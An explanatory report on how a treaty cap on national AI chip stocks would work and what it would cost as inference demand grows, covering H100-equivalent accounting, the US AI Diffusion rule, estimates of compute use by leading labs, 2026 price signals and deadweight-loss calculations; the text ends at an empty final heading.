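# The Economic Cost of Capping National AI Chip Stocks as Inference Demand Grows

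## What would a national cap on AI chips count, and how does it differ from a limit on their use?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications and additions that AI models require. It does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own. One chip can cost as much as a car and draws about as much power as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of these chips by late 2025.

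Leading AI developers need AI chips by the tens of thousands, so people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have considered limiting them by treaty, in one of two broad ways. A stock cap limits the number of chips, or the total chip capacity, that a country may hold. A use limit instead restricts what owners may do with their chips, usually by forbidding training runs above a certain size. No international agreement of either kind is in force.

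### Three jobs for the same chip

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that helps people cook. To build the next version, it trains a model by running it through a vast body of text and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Before committing to the full run, its engineers do experiments in which they train a dozen small trial versions, some with more cookbooks in the text and some with fewer, and discard most of them. The compute used for training and experiments is called R&D compute. Inference is running a trained model to produce an answer or an action, such as a recipe when a user enters some ingredients.

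Inference is the use of AI chips that users see, but it isn't necessarily the largest. OpenAI, for example, spent most of its computing on research in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Any treaty faces the difficulty that the same chips can be used for training, research and inference, and their owner can shift them between these uses from one week to the next. A cap on the chips therefore constrains inference as well as research.

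### A common unit

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count says little. The usual fix is to measure each against one reference chip, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, defines the H100-equivalent (H100e) as follows: take the peak number of dense 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divide it by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips. (Eight bits is the precision of the numbers; "dense" rules out a shortcut that skips zeros.)

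A hypothetical data center with a thousand chips of each of five types illustrates the conversion. The ratios come from that database and Epoch AI's accompanying methodology notes. Those for the A100 and the 910C are derived from these sources by division.

| Chip (1,000 of each) | H100e per chip | H100e in all |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 770 |
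| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 320 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 260 |
| Total: 5,000 chips | | 4,650 |

The TPUs supply half the capacity. If the owner replaced the A100s and the Siyuans with more TPUv7s, the building would still hold 5,000 chips, but its capacity would rise to 8,670 H100e.

Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' specifications on paper. Its main weakness for judging how a cap would affect users is that it ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. The speed of an answer often depends on that rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cap set in H100e would therefore limit service to users less than it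 limits raw arithmetic, at least while that gap persists, and a country would have good reason to buy chips with fast memory.

### Stock and flow

A stock is what exists at a given moment. A flow is what arrives or leaves over a period. For chips the two fit together like this:

next year's stock = this year's stock + new chips − retired chips

The last term matters because chips wear out or become outdated. According to Epoch AI's notes, the typical life of Nvidia's data-center chips is probably three to six years.

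Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1 million H100e, adds 600,000 a year and retires 200,000. Without any limit, it has 1.4 million after one year and 1.8 million after two. Under a ban on sales, it adds no new chips, so the stock shrinks by 200,000 a year and reaches zero after five years unless owners keep old chips running longer. Under a freeze, new chips can only replace retired ones, so the country buys 200,000 a year and stays at 1 million indefinitely.

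A ceiling of 1.5 million H100e has no effect in the first year. In the second year, the country can add only 300,000 H100e instead of 600,000, and from the third year it can only replace the chips it retires. Economists say that a ceiling binds when it starts to change what people do. Until then, the country has headroom, which is the gap between the capped stock and the stock needed for current use.

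These measures have different economic costs, though people sometimes speak of them as one policy at different strengths. A sales ban eventually takes away service that users already have. A freeze leaves today's capacity in place but blocks growth, and a high ceiling costs little until demand gets near it.

### What the drafters of a cap would have to decide

The closest example of a national cap on AI chips is the AI Diffusion framework, a US export rule from January 2025. The United States imposed it on countries that buy its chips, rather than negotiating a treaty with them. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct, but its drafters had to settle most of the questions that negotiators of a cap would face.

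A national cap can limit the number of chips or their total computing capacity. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a limit equal to 50,000 advanced GPUs for each country that was not a close ally, and double that for governments that signed an arrangement with Washington. But the legal quota was 790 million units of total processing performance, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Total processing performance is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit width of its numbers, which gives about 15,800 units for an H100-class chip.

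Capping total computing capacity was the sensible choice, because a cap on the number of chips would do very little to restrain growth in capacity. According to Epoch AI, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If a country kept the same number of chips and replaced a fifth of them every year, its capacity would eventually grow at the same rate, or about tenfold in five years.

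The rule also had to determine whose limit each chip counted against. A chip in Malaysia that an American company owns and a Chinese developer rents could count against Malaysia, the United States or China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance on the rule, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an ordinary company's purchases counted against the country that hosted the chips, but a company with a special authorization got its own allocation there. Other provisions depended on where a firm was headquartered. Authorized American firms had to keep at least half of their computing in the United States, and firms from the most favored group of countries could place no more than 7% in any single country of the middle group, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, another law firm's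 summary. Firms could avoid a cap based only on location by building abroad, and a country could avoid one based only on ownership by renting chips.

A cap can be a fixed number, a permitted rate of growth, or a ratio between countries. The Diffusion rule set a rising limit for authorized companies from the middle group, at 100,000 H100e in each country by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Steptoe interprets the schedule as a way to keep those countries at least a year behind the frontier. The choice is more contentious between rivals. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so a freeze on both would lock in a ratio of roughly seven to one. An equal cap would constrain the United States long before it constrained China.

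A treaty's counting rules can matter as much as the limit it sets. *Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, notes that the Diffusion allocations were cumulative, so each quarter's figure included everything from earlier quarters. A lasting treaty that counted deliveries this way, without subtracting retired chips, would grow tighter every year because scrapped chips would still count against the quota. The paper also describes an exemption for small orders, up to 26.9 million units of processing performance per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty customers buying up to that limit would have matched a whole national quota, and none of their purchases would have counted against it.

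A cap also requires a definition of an AI chip. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for an international register of chips, would include any chip that could feasibly be a significant part of training a high-risk model. That excludes phones and laptops, and most writers exclude gaming cards too. Epoch AI does so partly because close to 90% of Nvidia's recent revenue comes from its data-center business. Excluding gaming cards is convenient and probably doesn't make a count less accurate today, but the boundary will change. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year, so hardware that is excluded now may need to be counted later.

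### Limiting the use instead

A use limit restricts particular activities rather than the number of chips. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let existing chips continue serving users. The "cap" in *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* is also a use limit, since it sets a threshold on the computing used to develop a system. Under such a rule, the cooking company could answer ten times as many questions next year, on ten times as many chips, provided it kept any training below the threshold.

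One argument for capping the stock of chips rather than their use is that inspectors can count chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left at once if governments let them into the data centers. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors probably cannot distinguish training from inference by power consumption alone when a well-resourced state is trying to hide the difference. They could rerun a sample of the declared work, but only in a facility that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart saw more promise in restricting the cabling, for example by giving groups of 128 chips fast links among themselves and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers but not the heavy traffic of distributed training.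 Most of their methods needed years of development.

The advantage is real but easy to overstate, because the census is incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) used Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million chips and found that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. But a use limit needs the same census plus continuous monitoring. *Article VII* of the model treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* provides for permanent checks inside declared facilities. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic.

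The other argument concerns what happens when a country breaks its word. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second at its peak, and half of that is a reasonable guess for a real training run. So:

days needed = operations in the run ÷ (H100e × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

A country with 100,000 H100e could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in under twelve days. With 10,000 it would need almost four months, and with 1,000 more than three years. These figures leave out preparation, breakdowns and losses from slow connections, all of which add time. A limit on use therefore leaves a country with working chips that it could use to break the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make the time to a breakout too short, whereas a country that had dismantled its chips and supply chain might need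 a decade or more to rebuild. They accept this risk to preserve the uses that the limit would still allow, and rely on verification and the will to enforce it.

Those surviving uses are the main case for a use limit. The commentary on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI*, from the same model treaty, considers a ban on making new AI chips and sets it aside, partly because the world would lose whatever those chips could have produced outside AI research and development, even though the people behind it think the technology could kill everyone.

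The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, objects more bluntly that the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control does not suit AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose capability and not a class of weapons. Chips can still be counted, since they are physical objects made by a handful of firms. The objection is stronger when applied to economic cost, because a country that gives up accelerators may lose some customer service, medical software and programming help, while it would not lose these by giving up missiles.

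How much an economy would lose from a cap on its AI chips depends on how high the cap is. Breakout calculations favor a low cap, but users need a high one. Evidence about chips and prices can be used to estimate the loss as demand for inference grows, but it cannot settle whether averting the danger would be worth that loss.

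## How much AI computing serves users today, and how fast is that use growing?

A common claim is that most AI computing now serves users. If so, a cap on chips would restrict customers more than laboratories. The consulting firm Deloitte estimates that inference took up a third of all AI computing in 2023 and half in 2025, and projects that it will reach roughly two-thirds in 2026.

Those are shares of computing, and shares of money or chips could be quite different. A chip writing out an answer spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it does fewer operations than it could. Counting operations therefore gives a smaller share for inference than counting chips. Deloitte also expects the market for chips optimized for inference to pass $50 billion in 2026, but that figure isn't the full cost of inference, because ordinary accelerators serve users too.

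A stock cap applies to chips, so the relevant measure is how many chips serve users. Companies rarely disclose this number, but Epoch AI has partly reconstructed it from power figures, company accounts and press reports.

### How many chips are running?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The number of physical chips was about the same, so the average chip was roughly as powerful as an H100.

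The estimate starts from the chipmakers' accounts. Nvidia, for instance, had $111 billion of revenue from computing products in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, using what the company says about its earnings, then uses each model's price to work out how many chips Nvidia sold. Retired chips are not subtracted from the total, but this makes little difference so far because chips from the last two years make up most of the capacity.

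Some of the chips sold were not yet running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware, though by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Chips can also spend time at the firms that assemble servers. If the typical delay between sale and use is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. A short delay changes the estimate this much because the stock was tripling every year. A treaty that counted deliveries would have included 4 to 8 million H100e that weren't yet running.

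### What the leading developers use

Most of the public evidence concerns five developers. The medians and 90% intervals below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and cover all chips, owned or rented, that each developer uses for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Computing used, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
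| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centers |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's running stock if that stock was 16 million and 51% if it was 12 million. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five together used less than half is therefore probable but not certain.

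The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power to computing by way of the chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. For a mixture like OpenAI's, this comes to about 945 H100e per megawatt, so:

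1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

The full model accounts for older chips and for uncertainty about what OpenAI meant by "power", and gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation, based on the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives 1.64 million. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their similar results are reassuring.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but OpenAI had reasons to slant the comparison. Anthropic's reported spending on computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain why Anthropic was further behind in spending than in capacity. The campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana provides a physical check. It held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic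 rents much more elsewhere.

The DeepMind estimate starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing goes to the cloud business, which sells computing and AI services to other companies. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. Both guesses could be far off. The Meta estimate also depends on a guess, which Epoch AI calls "vibe-sy", that slightly over half of the company's running chips serve its AI laboratory.

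### Research still takes about half

OpenAI split its 2025 computing spending roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after spending more on R&D the year before. If both kinds of work use chips of similar cost, the chips were divided the same way, and research and training occupied about 900,000 H100e.

Other developers seem to have used a larger share of their computing for research. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind used very roughly 1 million H100e for R&D, based on a line in Alphabet's accounts that consists mainly of shared AI research. Together, these figures suggest that R&D used somewhat more than half of the 4.5 million H100e at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. SpaceXAI and Meta have published nothing comparable. The claim that most computing at the leading laboratories served users in 2025 is therefore unproven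 and may well be false.

The share of AI computing that serves users depends on whose chips one counts. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, which OpenAI can't use for research. Those chips may be equal to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. If they are, counting them lowers R&D's share of the computing behind OpenAI's models from 50% to 40%, so most of that computing serves users.

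Some inference serves research rather than customers, such as when an OpenAI scientist asks a coding agent to set up an experiment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A high share of computing going to inference therefore doesn't show that the public is getting most of the benefit, and it will become a less reliable sign of this as laboratories automate their own work.

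### The other ten million H100e

If 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, about 10 million were outside the five laboratories. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown, but its estimates for Google and Meta cover part of the total.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that appear in a feed, are a large use of AI computing that few people think of as AI service. Meta's recommender models are large, have the same general design as a chatbot, and make trillions of recommendations a day. On the median estimates, Meta had about 0.8 million H100e in use outside its AI laboratory, mostly for recommendations, and Google had roughly 0.7 million for internal work unrelated to DeepMind, such as advertising, translation and maps. Together that is about as much computing as DeepMind used. All these chips would count toward a cap.

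Cloud customers use another large part of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, but they rent much of that to others. Google's cloud business alone had perhaps 1.1 million H100e that weren't running DeepMind's models, including some that Anthropic rented.

That leaves at least 7 million H100e with no rough public estimate of how they are allocated. Smaller model developers use some of them. Chinese firms must account for a good part, since none of the five laboratories is Chinese. Others are used to generate images and sound, for problems in biology and robotics, or to run open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate. Microsoft and Amazon also use some, possibly many, to develop their own models.

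Deloitte's figure of two-thirds for inference is plausible for the world as a whole, but it depends heavily on chips about which very little is known. Suppose the five laboratories devoted half of their 6.1 million H100e to inference. For inference to reach two-thirds of a running stock of 16 million, it would have to occupy 77% of the chips outside the laboratories. That seems reasonable, because a company that ranks posts or runs somebody else's open-weight model has much less training to do than OpenAI. If only 12 million H100e were running and the laboratories gave 40% to inference, the required share would be 94%, which is hard to believe. Deloitte's figure for 2025, one half, is much easier to accept.

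### Supply is growing more slowly than it was

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its more recent figures cover only new chips. According to the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

The stock grows at a different rate from sales. It tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million H100e to 20 million, an increase of about 13 million. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, they will reach 33 million in 2026 and bring the total to 53 million. The stock would then grow 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, gradually approaching the growth rate of sales. If the stock instead grew 3.4-fold in 2026, the rate Epoch AI was using in May 2026, it would reach 68 million by the end of the year, 15 million more.

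These figures are extrapolations, and growth could speed up or slow down. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July. Shipments of Google's chips, meanwhile, were accelerating. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100e, double the capacity it had shipped the quarter before.

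The 2.5-fold annual growth comes from better chips and higher spending. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so spending must have grown by about 68% a year (1.49 × 1.68 ≈ 2.5). That fits the large cloud companies' capital spending, which has been growing at about 70% a year. More than half of the growth therefore depends on budgets rising every year.

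### Demand looks faster, but the unit is poor

Demand for AI is harder to measure than supply. The usual measure is the number of tokens that models read and write. A token is a fragment of text, often a little shorter than a word, and companies charge by the token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) collected several proxies for demand. Google claimed to be processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. Exponential View, a research newsletter, put the world total at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both totals had been growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

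Token counts measure how much use the existing chips supported, not how many requests went unmet or how many customers would have paid for more at the same price. If the number of tokens processed grew tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, then either the average token needed about a third as much capacity as the year before, or companies moved chips over from other work. The difference between the two growth rates therefore doesn't show that demand is outgrowing supply by a factor of three every year.

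Some tokens also take far more computing than others. Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses 32 billion of its internal numbers, or parameters, for each token. A model that uses a tenth as many needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic per token, so it may produce ten times as many tokens with the same amount of computing. If Google puts a short summary from a small model above millions of search results, its token count rises sharply but its computing use barely increases.

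Input length matters even more. Epoch AI calculated that the world's newest Nvidia chips, which make up about 40% of total capacity, could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. The rate falls to 6 billion at 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of a coding agent, and to 500 million at 128,000, which a long coding session can easily reach. These chips could comfortably have met all of the world's demand if it had consisted of short questions, but they would have had difficulty producing the same number of output tokens for long programming tasks.

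The growth in use seems to come from long tasks. Epoch AI estimated how large this demand could become by looking at the heaviest users it could find. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and roughly 47% of them used AI daily in mid-2025. If all these daily users used AI as heavily as those at Apple or Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With very long inputs, the upper part of that range is several times what the newest chips could supply.

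This scenario assumes a $300 daily allowance that most programmers don't have and many would not spend if their employers offered it. It also leaves out every other profession. It is useful mainly for showing that a single occupation could absorb the newest chips without an implausible change in behavior, since some people already work this way.

Revenue can reflect the value of AI use better than token counts do, because customers who pay more for a large model's tokens presumably value them more. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It was approaching $45 billion by May. But a company can increase its revenue by taking customers from competitors or raising prices, even if total AI use doesn't grow.

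Figures from later in 2026 suggest wider use, but they are counts of people or papers, not measures of computing. The share of new mathematics preprints on one large archive that included an acknowledgment of AI help rose from 4% in April to 25% by August, according to Epoch AI. Part of that increase may be because researchers became more willing to disclose their use of AI.

Supply for long tasks is also growing faster than the 3.4-fold rate implies, since capacity for agentic inference rose 4.6-fold. If demand was growing tenfold, this would narrow the gap but not close it. The demand evidence suggests that use is growing several-fold a year, probably faster than the chip stock, but no one can yet say by how much in units of computing.

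### Signs of scarcity in 2026

Prices are better evidence of a shortage than token counts, because they also reflect demand that suppliers cannot meet. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, as expected for a chip that better chips are replacing. The trend reversed in 2026, when rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% between the start of the year and May. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the increase.

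Anthropic also rationed access by cutting customers' quotas during peak hours and offering incentives to use its models at other times. Prices therefore reflect only part of the shortage, because a customer who runs out of quota pays the same subscription for less use.

Then developers started renting computing from their rivals. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, for all of one data center and part of another. The first, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had run xAI's own models since 2024, and the second, Colossus 2, is larger. A year's rent at that rate is more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. Google, which owns more AI chips than any other company, agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026.

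Google's contract implies a rough price for the autumn. The chips are probably from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which would make them equivalent to about 280,000 H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. At about 730 hours a month, Google is paying around $4.50 per H100e per hour. In August 2025, a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 for long rentals. The difference is about threefold, far more than a 30% rise in the general market could explain. The contract may have had shorter or otherwise more expensive terms, and Google may have paid extra to get so many working chips at once. One deal can't establish a market price, but Google has alternatives and would be unlikely to pay this much if computing were easy to find.

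The same deals show that the shortage was uneven. SpaceX had hundreds of thousands of chips that it preferred to rent out, while Anthropic was turning users away at busy times. None of this evidence separates users' demand for chips from researchers' demand, because a laboratory that needs chips for a training run bids up the price just as one with too many customers does.

### How much growth a cap would interrupt

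The leading developers' computing has grown faster than the world's chip stock because they have been taking a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their computing can't grow faster than the industry's.

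The industry would find it hard to expand computing faster. Spending on AI data centers and chips was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US economic output. To quadruple computing every year, companies would have to more than double that spending annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

The cost of a cap depends on how much the chip stock would have grown without one. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock would reach about 137 million H100e at the end of 2027. If spending instead stayed flat after 2026 and only the chips improved, it would reach about 103 million. A worldwide cap of 110 million would hold back the AI industry by then in the first case but not in the second.

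## What does an economy lose when a chip cap binds?

When a cap is below the number of chips companies would otherwise buy, the existing chips can't serve everyone at the old price, so the price of computing rises until some buyers drop out. The economy loses the value of what those buyers would have done with the computing, minus what it would have cost to serve them.

### Ten buyers and five hours

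Suppose ten people each want an hour on a chip, and an hour costs $2 to supply, including electricity, wear and a normal return for the owner. A programmer values the hour most, at $11. The next person values it at $10, the next at $9, and so on down to $2 for someone who wants a picture for a birthday card. With plenty of chips, the price is $2 and all ten buy.

A cap cuts the supply to five hours. The price rises to $6, and everyone who values an hour at $6 or less stops buying. The five lost uses were worth $20 in total (6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2) and would have cost $10 to serve, so the economy is $10 worse off.

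Buyers as a group lose $30. Of that, $20 goes to the owners of the chips, because the five remaining buyers each pay $4 extra. The owners do nothing new to earn it. Their gain cancels most of the buyers' loss in the national total, so the country loses much less than the buyers do. A company with a large stock of chips could therefore profit from a cap that makes the country poorer.

### The same sum for a whole market

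Price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers react to price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% rise in price cuts the quantity bought by about 1%. Call it ε and assume, for simplicity, that it is the same at every price. If quantity q is a fraction of what users would buy without a cap, and price is a multiple of the uncapped price, then:

price = q^(−1/ε)

A cap that allows half the uncapped quantity therefore multiplies the price by 2^(1/ε). The net loss is the area between the demand curve and the cost of supply, which is 1 in these units, across all the uses that disappear:

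net loss ÷ uncapped spending = ∫ (q^(−1/ε) − 1) dq, from q = ½ to q = 1

The integral is 1 − ½ = 0.50 for ε = 0.5, ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.19 for ε = 1, and 0.586 − ½ ≈ 0.09 for ε = 2.

Converting these shares into dollars requires a figure for spending on inference. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate how much electricity American AI data centers use, convert it into hours of chip time, and price those hours at market rental rates. This gives $37 billion of AI computing in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume that half of this computing was inference, since hardly any data exist on the split, so the inference figure for 2025 is about $110 billion.

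| Elasticity ε | Price multiplies by | Owners of chips gain | Net loss, share of uncapped spending | Net loss, US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | $164 billion | 50% | $55 billion |
| 1 | 2 | $55 billion | 19% | $21 billion |
| 2 | 1.4 | $23 billion | 9% | $9 billion |

Even the largest of these losses is less than 0.2% of US output. The transfer from users to owners is two to three times as large as the net loss, so complaints about a cap would probably be out of proportion to its cost to the economy.

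When ε is 0.5, users pay four times the price for half the service, so total spending doubles. Rising revenue therefore doesn't prove that a cap is harmless, because the higher prices that hurt customers can also raise the industry's revenue.

### A fixed cap gets more expensive

The loss grows faster than the cut in inference, because small cuts remove only uses barely worth their cost, while deeper cuts also remove uses that people value highly. With ε = 1, a cap that removes a tenth of inference causes a loss of about 0.5% of what users would have spent without the cap. The loss rises to 64% when the cap removes three-quarters of inference and 140% when it removes nine-tenths. It can exceed 100% because users were getting more from the service than they paid for it.

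If demand keeps growing, a fixed cap becomes more restrictive each year. Suppose the US government had frozen American inference at its 2025 level, and that without the freeze inference would have grown 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and spending on it 68% a year. The freeze would allow 40% of the uncapped quantity after one year and 16% after two. With ε = 1, the net loss would be $58 billion in the first year and roughly $300 billion, or about 1% of US output, in the second.

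Those figures are probably too high for a real freeze. A cap covers research chips too, so a laboratory short of capacity could cancel experiments to keep serving customers. Higher computing prices would also give engineers more reason to use computing efficiently. Still, a cap that costs almost nothing when it starts to bind can become expensive within two or three years.

### How strongly do buyers react to price?

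The loss depends heavily on the elasticity, and is more than five times as large at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 2. The best available estimate, from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), covers a small part of the market. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many suppliers through one connection. Several suppliers often run the same open-weight model at different prices, which let the paper compare 32,539 daily observations of price and usage without mistaking the effect of model quality for the effect of price.

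A comparison that ignored differences in quality between models gave an elasticity of 0.55. Controlling for the model raised the estimate to 1.08. The most careful version gave 1.11, but its margin of error includes values well below 1.

A national cap would produce a weaker reaction than that, because a developer who leaves an expensive supplier on OpenRouter usually moves to a cheaper one running the same model. A cap raises the price everywhere, so developers can avoid it only by using less or choosing something that needs less computing. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap suppliers automatically, which makes developers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also describes demand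 as inelastic overall, although hobbyists move to cheaper models while businesses with important tasks pay high prices.

Developers buy tokens, but a cap restricts computing, so the elasticity of demand for tokens must be converted into one for computing. On Korinek and McKelvey's assumptions, customers pay $1.50 for a service that uses $1 of computing. If computing doubles in price and the seller passes on only the extra dollar, the customer's price rises by 67%. A token elasticity of 1 then corresponds to a computing elasticity of about 0.67, and halving inference would cost 33% of uncapped spending instead of 19%.

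Switching to smaller models has the opposite effect, since a user can process the same number of tokens with much less computing. Users have plenty of room to switch. Demirer and colleagues found that, at any given time, the cheapest tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times less than the most expensive tenth. But users don't find the cheap models equivalent. Open-weight models cost 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet in December 2025 they supplied only about a quarter of the tokens on OpenRouter.

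Nobody has measured the elasticity for computing as a whole. A value between 0.5 and 1 seems more plausible than 2 for the first year or so of a binding cap. The figure is probably higher over several years, because buyers could redesign their products and change their habits.

### Markups and rationing raise the bill

The table assumes that users pay only what computing costs. If sellers charge more, even the least valuable use is worth more than it costs to provide, so the economy loses value from the first use the cap eliminates. Korinek and McKelvey's figures are $1.50 in revenue and 10 cents of labor for each dollar of computing. With those figures and the same demand curve applied to the marked-up price, a cap that cuts inference by half costs the economy $104 billion for ε = 0.5, $54 billion for ε = 1 and $36 billion for ε = 2. The markup pays for training models, but companies have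 already spent that money, so serving fewer customers doesn't save it.

The calculation also assumes that compute goes to whoever will pay the most for it. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, the largest models would be used for the most productive work, such as coding, while everyday users moved to smaller ones, which would keep the loss low. But companies are reluctant to raise subscription prices and may cut quotas instead, as Anthropic did. The loss could then be larger, because a quota can interrupt a valuable task while a trivial one continues.

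With ε = 2 and no markup, removing the least valuable half of uses costs 9% of uncapped spending, while removing a random half costs 50%. A government that imposed a cap and then held down the price of computing to protect consumers could easily make the cap several times more expensive. With an elasticity of 1 or less, the cost of random removal has no finite value because the formula gives the first uses unlimited value, which is also a reason not to trust the formula for extremely tight caps.

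### What users think the tools are worth

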